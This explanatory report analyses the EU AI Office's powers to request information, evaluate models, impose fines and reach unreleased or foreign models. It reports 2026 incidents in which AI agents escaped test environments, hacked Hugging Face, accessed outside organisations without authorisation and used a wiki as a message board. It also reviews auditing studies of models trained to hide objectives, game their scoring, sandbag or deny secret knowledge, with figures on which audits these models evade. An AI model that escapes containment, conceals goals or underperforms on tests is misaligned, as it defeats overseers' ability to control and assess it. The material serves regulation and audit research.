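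| Question staff during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order a company to keep records | No | Yes | Yes | No express power |
| Impose daily penalties | No clear power | Up to 5% of daily income or turnover | Up to 5% of daily income or turnover | Up to 5% of daily turnover |

The Office cannot order a company to keep records about a model, which may be the most serious gap in its power to examine training. During reinforcement learning, a model makes an enormous number of attempts at tasks, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to delete the records of them. By the time the Office has requested these records, read the reply and found it insufficient, they may no longer exist. The Office does have a retention power when it investigates a chatbot, and can order the company to keep all data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance. For the underlying model,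 it can only ask for the records early, and the company may already have deleted them.

The Office cannot search a company's premises for internal messages. Employee-level access would let evaluators use engineers' tools, but it would not show them, for example, an exchange in which an engineer warned that the model had started cheating and a manager replied that the release could not wait. Competition officials look for such messages when they search a company's premises, but the Office has to ask the company for them under Article 91 or rely on a whistleblower.

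Inspections are of limited use because the Omnibus allows them only at premises in the EU, and most of the leading companies train their models and base their engineers elsewhere. A search would be more useful at Mistral's offices in Paris than at OpenAI's in Dublin.

### From findings to measures

Neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules require the Commission to publish what an evaluation found, but it can act on the findings.

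Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission may request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

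The first item does not cover Article 55, which requires companies to test the most capable models and reduce their risks. If a company tests its model badly, the Commission cannot use that item to request better tests. It can fine the company for the infringement, or evaluate the model and, if the results are worrying enough, request measures to reduce the risk. Without an evaluation, the Commission has no explicit power to request a specific safeguard, such as retraining the model to refuse questions about nerve agents.

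Strangely, the most severe measures, withdrawal and recall, have the fewest conditions. Like every measure in Article 93, they must be "necessary and appropriate", but the text does not require an evaluation first. A court would surely expect solid evidence before it let the Commission remove a major model from the market, and an evaluation is the most obvious way to get it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

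A company that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine, but it can often avoid a formal request by negotiating. If, during a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, in which companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. The comparison is fair, but the AI Act has a weaker sanction for broken promises. For models, the rules mention only that the Commission may reopen its proceedings, while the Omnibus explicitly provides for fines when a company breaks a binding commitment about an AI system.

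The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and request measures before it opens proceedings, the formal process that can lead to a fine. If it opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it has to close them by a decision. It can reopen them if the measures did not work, if the company supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly, as they might after further training.

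In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. It must first find both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial (prima facie) evidence that the provider has infringed the Act. It therefore could not order these measures for a dangerous model whose provider appears to have complied with the Act.

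The power to impose interim measures looks legally vulnerable. It appears in Article 5 of the procedural rules, but neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions it. In the Digital Services Act and in competition law, the main legislation grants the power. The Commission could argue that interim measures are only an earlier, provisional use of its Article 93 power to restrict a model. A company whose European launch was blocked would have a strong reason to challenge that argument in court.

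### What a refusal can cost

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to comply with a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a requested measure, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

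Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that fail to answer requests or refuse access. Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match a different provision of the Act, which Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* describes as covering misleading information supplied to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The difference is large:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum under Article 101 | Maximum if the lower tier applied |
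|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | €200 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |

The fixed amount is the higher of the two for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For the smaller company in the table, the maximum is 5% of turnover, so a refusal could cost it a larger share of its turnover than it would cost the larger company.

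These are upper limits. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account any commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it a chance to respond. The EU Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

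A single fine may not be enough to make a company give access to its model. Once it has paid €600 million, Article 101 gives it no clear reason to do so the next day. Daily penalties are meant to solve this problem, but neither Article 101 nor the procedural rules give the Commission the power to impose them on a model provider. Both mention a "periodic penalty payment", Article 101 in its list of factors that determine the amount and the procedural rules in their provisions on time limits, but these references may be left over from an earlier version. The Commission's stronger threat is to restrict or withdraw the model, which would cost the company its European revenue for as long as it refused access.

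Time is less of a problem, because the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. Requests for information, requests for access and invitations to a dialogue in the same investigation each restart the period, up to a total of ten years. If a company gave a false answer in March 2027 and the Commission requested access to the model in March 2030 in that investigation, the Commission could impose a fine until March 2035. Further steps could extend this to March 2037, or longer if a court case suspended the period.

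### No confirmed evaluation so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly confirmed any evaluation under Article 92. But on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

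As far as is publicly known, the Office then only asked further questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that these questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Office acted because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

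That does not yet meet the compliance ground for an evaluation, because Article 92 requires the information gathered *under Article 91* to be insufficient, and voluntary disclosures don't count. If the replies to the formal requests are also inadequate, the Office will be able to use that ground. It could have used the risk ground in any case, provided the Act covers the models involved.

The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so one could also be under way without the public knowing. The Office is at least preparing for evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, which presumably means evaluations by people who work inside the company for a time. It is less clear whether the Office could order an evaluation over this summer's incidents, because Constantin reports that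 lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to them.

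## Unreleased models, research and foreign companies

The AI Office can examine a model only if the AI Act covers it. Coverage is rarely in doubt once a model is on sale in Europe, but companies test their models for months before release and often use them internally during that time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. The paper also cites an early 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

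### The exclusion for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exemption narrow, so OpenAI could hardly use it for a model it also means to sell. Pistillo's examples are models built purely for experiments, such as one that researchers train to misbehave so they can see whether safety training removes the behaviour.

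The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits scientific research to work done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. REACH counts scaling up a production process as product development. By analogy, a company that uses a model to make its training run more efficiently is developing a product. Pistillo concedes that the analogy works less well for scale, since the particle collider at CERN is enormous but used for pure science. Scientific research is also a much broader category under the EU's privacy law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. If the courts adopted that meaning, companies could claim the exemption far more often.

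Article 2(8), which matters more in practice, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, whatever the purpose. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety tests all seem to count as development or testing, but Pistillo considers it unsettled whether the exclusion covers every stage.

The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An agent (a model that acts by itself, using tools such as a web browser) that breaks out of a simulated environment onto the open internet is not being tested in this sense, because nobody intended it to leave. The Commission would have a better case if the company had deliberately connected the agent to the internet, but it would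 still have to explain why a rule about systems also covers the underlying model.

Article 2(8) does not prevent the Office from examining a model's training once the model is on the EU market. Article 53 then requires the company to document how it trained the model, and nearly all of that training happened before release. The dispute is over whether the Office can act before a model reaches the market, and whether it can act on models that never do.

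### Duties that begin before release

Some of the Act's duties make little sense if they start only when a model is released. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, and signatories of the Code's safety chapter agree to assess these risks throughout the model's life cycle. Lexis+ notes that the Commission has acknowledged in a question-and-answer paper that certain duties relate to the development stage.

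The duty to notify is the best textual support for this reading, because it applies as soon as a company knows that its model *will* cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notification includes the estimated computing power and how it was calculated.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula. The company knows this before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. If training takes 90 days at a steady pace, the model crosses the threshold on day 50. The extra duties apply from that day, so on this reading the company has to assess and reduce systemic risks during the last 40 days of training, before any customer has used the model.

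A company could reasonably argue that, under the Act's definitions, it has no general-purpose model during its first training run, so it is not yet a provider and has nothing to notify. On this reading, the rule on notifying a model that will cross the threshold could still apply when a company continues to train a model it already sells. But a recital, one of the Act's explanatory introductory paragraphs, explains that early notice is possible because companies allocate computing power in advance and can know the total before training is complete. That explanation fits new models better than updates.

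The most defensible position is probably somewhere in between. A company that intends to release a model in the EU must notify the Commission early and manage risks during development, and the Office can check after release whether it did. This gives some effect to both the duties and the exclusion. But if the company abandons the model or keeps it out of Europe, the Office never gets to make that check.

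The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by treating everything a company builds from one main pretraining run as the same model. Suppose a company released a model in March and is testing a version with more reinforcement learning in July. In the Commission's view, the model reached the market in March, so the July tests come after its release and the exclusion does not protect them. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could decide that a heavily retrained version is a new model.

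### Models that only the company's staff use

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission takes the view that the duties apply even to a model with no outside users if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would probably cover a model that screens chatbot conversations for abuse, but not one that summarises staff meetings.

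A model that writes code for its own successor is harder to classify. The company could argue that this work is not essential to the chatbot it sells, because its engineers could do it more slowly themselves. That argument gets weaker as models do more of the work.

Pistillo argues more broadly that internal use would be enough to trigger the Act's duties. Staff usually use a model inside a system with tools and permissions, rather than on its own. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service by supplying it for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market.

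There are two problems with this. First, the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote. Second, the use has to be in the Union, and most of the leading companies' engineers work elsewhere. Pistillo replies that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, for example when researchers in California send a system's results to colleagues in Europe. But that rule applies to AI systems, and a company could avoid it by keeping the results away from its European offices.

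His best point is that if internal general-purpose models were exempt, the AI Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing a clear rule. California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, but the AI Act has no equivalent sentence.

| Situation | If the duties start at release | If the duties cover the whole life cycle |
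|---|---|---|
| The Office asks how a company trained a model now on the EU market | Covered | Covered |
| A company is training a new model that will cross 10^25 operations | Not covered yet | Covered, at least for notification |
| Staff use an unreleased model to run a service sold in the EU | Covered, on the Commission's view | Covered |
| Staff in the US use an unreleased model to build its successor | Probably not covered | Arguable |
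| Researchers build a small model only to study deception | Exempt | Exempt |

### The agents that escaped in summer 2026

These questions became urgent in July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Anthropic model that attacked three organisations had also reached the internet during a test. The Commission was discussing cybersecurity with both companies by 1 August, the day before its powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

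In another case, which came to light in September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Cornelißen notes that the Commission's spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, although Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. The report does not prove that OpenAI accepts that the Act covers its agents, since a cautious company might file one anyway.

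Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Office sent requests to the two companies in October. It asked for more detail than they had volunteered, including whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. In November the Commission asked for further information, which Uuk lists as the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question is the most closely related to training, since badly chosen rewards can make models harder to monitor.

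On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Several lawyers doubt that the Commission has authority to pursue the incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, an anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and the OpenAI incident did affect customers in the EU. Euronews reported that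 the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

Scannell's argument fits the Act's wording better. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agent broke in, and neither definition mentions effects on the market. The comparison with a virus doesn't show that the Act gives a regulator the power to act, though it is a good reason to want a regulator to have that power.

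Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems more promising because the Commission would not have to treat an escape as a release. It could treat the escape as evidence of how well the company had met its Article 55 duty to assess the risks of development.

The strength of this argument depends on which models the agents were running on. If OpenAI was testing a new version of a model that it already sold in Europe, the guidelines support the Commission. If the model was new and OpenAI later released it in Europe, the Commission could ask after the release what the company had done to contain it. If OpenAI never released it there, the Commission would need the courts to accept a very broad reading of the life cycle.

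Both companies have replied to the requests, so no court has yet had to settle the question. US authorities are investigating too. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, sent both companies compulsory demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The FTC's authority does not depend on whether a model has reached the EU market.

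### Access to Anthropic's Mythos models

Before August 2026, the Commission could not compel a company to let it test a model. This became a political problem that spring, when Mythos, a line of Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities, arrived. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Virkkunen replied that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic had by then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

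ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had released the model to selected partners three months earlier. Cornelißen says ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This happened after the Commission's powers began, but nothing public suggests that it used them. ENISA, a separate agency that helps the EU and its member states with cybersecurity, has no power of its own under the AI Act to order access, so Anthropic can negotiate the terms. ENISA can find out what Mythos 5 can do to a computer network, but it cannot require Anthropic to hand over the weights, switch off logging or explain how it trained the model. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so its findings may reach the Office if the terms of access allow. To examine the model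 on terms it sets itself, the Office would need an access decision.

Anthropic might then dispute whether Mythos 5 is on the EU market. A limited release can count as being on the market, because the Act covers the first supply of a model for commercial use there, even free of charge. One European company among the selected partners would probably be enough. If all the partners were outside the EU, the Commission would have a much harder case. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

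### Enforcing the Act against foreign companies

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after release, and gives it to the Office on request. The Office can write to the representative instead of the provider.

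A foreign provider's representative in the EU guarantees the Office an address and a set of documents, but not much more. The representative may be a law firm or consultancy without a copy of the weights or access to the training logs. Article 101 provides for fines on providers, not their representatives. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. The explanation is a useful warning, but the resignation leaves the Office without a contact in the EU until the provider appoints a replacement.

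The Commission can enforce a fine through the courts of the member states, against the company's money and property there. Elsewhere it depends on foreign courts, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines. This is a minor obstacle with Google, which has offices and substantial revenue in Europe. A Chinese company that gives its model away and has no European assets could refuse to pay.

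The Office does not need a foreign court's help to restrict or withdraw a model if the company cares about its European customers. But if a company chose to leave the EU market, the Office would have little or no authority over its new models, even though an agent running on one of them could still break into a server in Frankfurt.

The US government can also make a model unavailable in Europe. Cornelißen cites the American blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to show how quickly this can happen. If a future block prevented foreign officials from using a model, Anthropic might have to disobey either the US government or the EU. The EU has been looking for a diplomatic solution. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU had failed to persuade Donald Trump to support a global AI pact, and renewed its efforts after his party lost both chambers of Congress in November.

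### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone in the EU to download has placed the model on the market. The Office can then examine the model without an access decision, because its experts can download the weights, run the model as often as they like on their own computers, and inspect its internal calculations without the company knowing.

Finding out how a company trained an open-weight model can be much harder than testing the model, because the published weights do not come with the training data, the scoring rules or the earlier checkpoints. The Office has to request these from the company, which may be in Hangzhou or Beijing and have no representative in Europe. Providers of open-source models don't have to appoint one unless the model carries systemic risk.

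Withdrawing a model would not affect existing copies either, because Article 93 lets the Commission request measures only from the provider, not from a platform that hosts the model's files.

Some companies try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in the model's licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the exclusion is clear and another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider. This gives the Office a company in Europe to hold responsible. But if the start-up in Lyon built its legal assistant on such a model, it could give the Office only the weights and whatever the original developer had published, because it never had the training records.

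## What different kinds of access reveal

An official examining an open-weight model has the weights but not the training records. For a proprietary model, the official might get only a chat window, or might get the weights, the logs and an engineer to explain them. How useful each kind of access is depends on the question. One of the hardest questions is whether training gave the model an undisclosed goal or ability.

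Evaluators need different evidence for abilities and goals. A model that once gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent has that ability, however often it failed before. A goal here means a consistent tendency to act towards some outcome, such as making code pass its tests whether or not the code works. A single case could be a mistake, so the evaluator needs to find a pattern. The pattern alone doesn't show whether the company trained for the tendency on purpose, rewarded it by accident, or introduced it through the pretraining text.

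Software engineers call testing black-box, grey-box or white-box depending on how much of a program the tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to AI models and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. In this scheme, an evaluator with only white-box access can study and change every weight but cannot see the training data.

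### Queries alone

With black-box access, an evaluator can run standard sets of questions, write prompts by hand, or have a program vary the prompts. To test for cheating, the evaluator could give the model impossible programming tasks and count how often it reports failure. To test for knowledge of nerve agents, the evaluator could ask about them in a few thousand ways.

Evaluators cannot test every possible input, because even a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000^20 forms, or about 10^94. They can find a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 ordinary runs by running the model enough times. But if the behaviour appears only when the user mentions a particular employer, they could send a billion prompts that don't mention that employer and never see it.

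Casper and colleagues raise other objections to black-box testing. Testers cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, their results depend on which prompts they thought of, and a company that knows the tests can train the model to pass them. Up to early 2024, publicly known outside audits of proprietary models had relied mainly on black-box access. They conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires white-box and outside-the-box access.

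In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Black-box tests give evidence about the model itself, such as whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent, whereas a chemistry paper in the training data does not prove that the model learned anything from it. The company does not have to expose its technology, and the auditor can run the same test on models built in different ways. The tests are also cheap enough to repeat.

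The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developers' intentions and whether they followed good practice, which is a large concession when the question is about training. They differ from Casper and colleagues mainly on who has to justify further access. They treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption, such as that the model has no hidden goal, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The auditor sets an acceptable rate of wrong accusations in advance and should get more access if queries alone cannot meet that standard.

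The standard matters because hidden goals may be rare. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden goal, and a test flags 80% of those models but also 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the test would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95. A company whose model was flagged could fairly reply that the test was probably wrong, and the Commission would need other evidence, such as training records, before it imposed a fine.

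### Probabilities, visible reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can therefore calculate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. For example, a model will produce an answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, once in 100,000 runs on average. An evaluator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that answer, but can calculate its probability from the token probabilities in a single pass. This works only for the exact wording that the evaluator has in mind, because the same dangerous advice in different words has its own probability.

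A model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, can show why it gave an answer. If the model writes that the tests check only three inputs and then produces code that handles only those three, the reasoning and code together are much better evidence of a tendency to cheat than the code alone. The reasoning can also help evaluators distinguish a model that cannot answer a chemistry question from one that can but declines.

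Another way to separate the two is to test the model without its filters, or to test a version the company never trained to refuse, which developers call a "helpful-only" model.

Checkpoints are the most useful of these versions for questions about training, because the evaluator can compare the model before and after a particular stage. If a model cheats on 2% of impossible programming tasks before reinforcement learning and on 30% afterwards, something in that stage almost certainly caused the increase. The evaluator can infer this without seeing any training records, but cannot tell from the comparison which reward was responsible.

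### Fine-tuning and the model's internal calculations

Evaluators who can train a model a little further may uncover hidden abilities. A handful of worked examples cannot teach a model chemistry, so if its chemistry answers improve dramatically after training on them, the knowledge was probably in the weights already, and the examples only changed whether the model used it.

White-box access also makes it more efficient to search for prompts that produce a suspected behaviour. An evaluator who has the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output. A program can use these gradients to guide the search instead of trying prompts blindly. Even a failed search is useful because, as Casper and colleagues argue, a model that withstands this stronger attack gives more assurance than one that withstands only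 hand-written prompts.

The evaluator can also read the activations, the numbers that the model calculates on its way from input to output. A common tool is a linear probe, which gives a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model, and researchers set the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples, say of honest and deceptive answers. A high score suggests deception. But the probe may have latched onto something that merely accompanied deception in the examples, such as a certain tone.

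A sparse autoencoder, a more exploratory tool, is a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea. If a feature for programming tests became active while the model discussed something else, an evaluator would have a lead to follow. The evaluator could not tell from the activations how the feature arose, however, because they record what the model is computing now and not what the company rewarded during training.

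### Training data, code and staff

The evaluator needs outside-the-box access to learn that history. For example, how much preferences count in a programming reward is set in a file at the company, and nobody can read it off the finished weights. The scoring code and the logs would show whether that setting changed during training.

Evaluators with such records can trace a problem to a dataset or a decision, and design tests that cover what the company's own tests missed. Casper and colleagues also count technical assistance from the developer as outside-the-box access. An engineer may know that a filter failed for two weeks, or which of 40 similarly named datasets went into the final run. The AI Office depends on the company's cooperation or on people who come forward for this kind of help.

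Published accounts are no substitute for access. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model OpenAI released in September, describes the training data in one sentence, stating that the datasets were diverse and that the company filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

Records have the opposite weakness to queries, because they don't show how the training affected the model. A dataset with a thousand examples of cheating may have had no noticeable effect, so the evaluator still has to test the model. The most convincing case would combine the two, using records to decide what to test for and queries to confirm that the model behaves that way.

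### Three levels of access

The Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what this includes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a standard that the Code mentions.

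| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, visible reasoning, versions without safety training, filters switched off | Output probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own scoring rule, direct access to the filters |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded, subjects covered in fine-tuning | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and of how the company selected them |
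| Company's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

Level 1 might suit a minor update or a model with little systemic risk. Level 2 might suit a model that is much more capable than the previous one. Level 3 is for cases such as when a model's release depends on the evaluation results.

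Deeper access brings greater burdens and risks for the company. Even at level 1, it has to assign staff to support the evaluators and may have to delay the release. At level 2, outsiders can work out parts of the model's architecture from the output probabilities, and a leak of their results could show others how to get around the safeguards. Level 3 carries the greatest risk, because activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, and that level 2 access is feasible today. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box access on a proprietary model. Some evaluators had not even had the time that level 1 requires. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI),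 a government research body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect it to change as practice improves. It applies to outsiders whom companies admit. For its own evaluations, the Commission can request the same access that employees have, which may go further than level 3.

The levels include surprisingly little about training. Level 2 adds nothing about the training data, because no company appeared to have given evaluators more than level 1 includes. None of the levels lists the code that scores a model's attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning, or the attempts themselves. This is understandable because the scheme is for measuring dangerous capabilities, so it focuses on what a model can do. To find out whether a badly chosen reward had given a model a tendency to cheat, the Office would have to ask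 for records that even level 3 leaves out.

### Experiments with planted goals

Researchers can compare kinds of access by deliberately training a model to pursue a hidden objective and testing which teams find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its scoring system and conceal that it did so, then asked four teams with different access to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Four teams and one model are too few to rank the kinds of access, and human teams cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

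*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator that can repeat the search any number of times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of a model with 70 billion weights one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing the expected answers into code when a programming problem is impossible. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which produced 56 models. The investigator, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, searched each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each search and succeeded if any of them was right.

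| What the investigator could use | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

All three helpers are black-box tools. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, white-box tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

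Extra information can evidently hinder an investigation. The "honesty" tool often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time looking into those faults. For the model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming tests. This was an excellent clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

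Evaluators would still need more than an ordinary chat window to use the best tools. The company would have to give them extra permissions, such as the ability to start the model's answer with words of their choice. The investigator was also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a better one might have understood the clue about programming tests.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model kept a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, an auditor model found the secret more than 90% of the time in the last two cases. White-box tools helped less. A model can refuse a direct question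 without drawing on the secret, in which case its activations contain little information about it. No method worked well on the secret word under direct questioning.

In a draft of that paper, white-box tools had looked far better. The researchers then noticed that two of the models had been trained almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. The advantage shrank when they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. Companies train on huge, varied datasets, so the traces of an undisclosed goal could be fainter still.

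*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a realistic evaluation for hidden abilities, a game run with researchers from UK AISI and two other organisations. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify those two. In the first phase, the second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that sandbagged and wrongly flagging the three that did not.

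In the second phase, the team could also fine-tune the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average expected from random guessing. However, fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The other models sometimes improved as well, so the team could not tell the two groups apart. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should therefore ask for permission to fine-tune it. Determining whether the model had been sandbagging is harder. With one team and so few models, the game cannot provide reliable error rates.

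The clearest evidence for the value of access to training data comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users, in narrow circumstances, to commit extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. In those circumstances, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time.

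A fixed set of black-box tests never detected that the model favoured a politician unless the testers already knew which one. Knowing only the circumstances did not help. When the testers knew the name, direct questioning was the most successful method, and it worked in 7% to 17% of attempts on the main models. A whistleblower who identified the politician could therefore help the Office more than another month of queries.

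Lamerton and Roger also had an AI model read random samples of 100 conversations from the training data and rate how worrying each conversation was. In the mixture where one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful. Where only one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, but an investigator needs only one such conversation to start asking questions.

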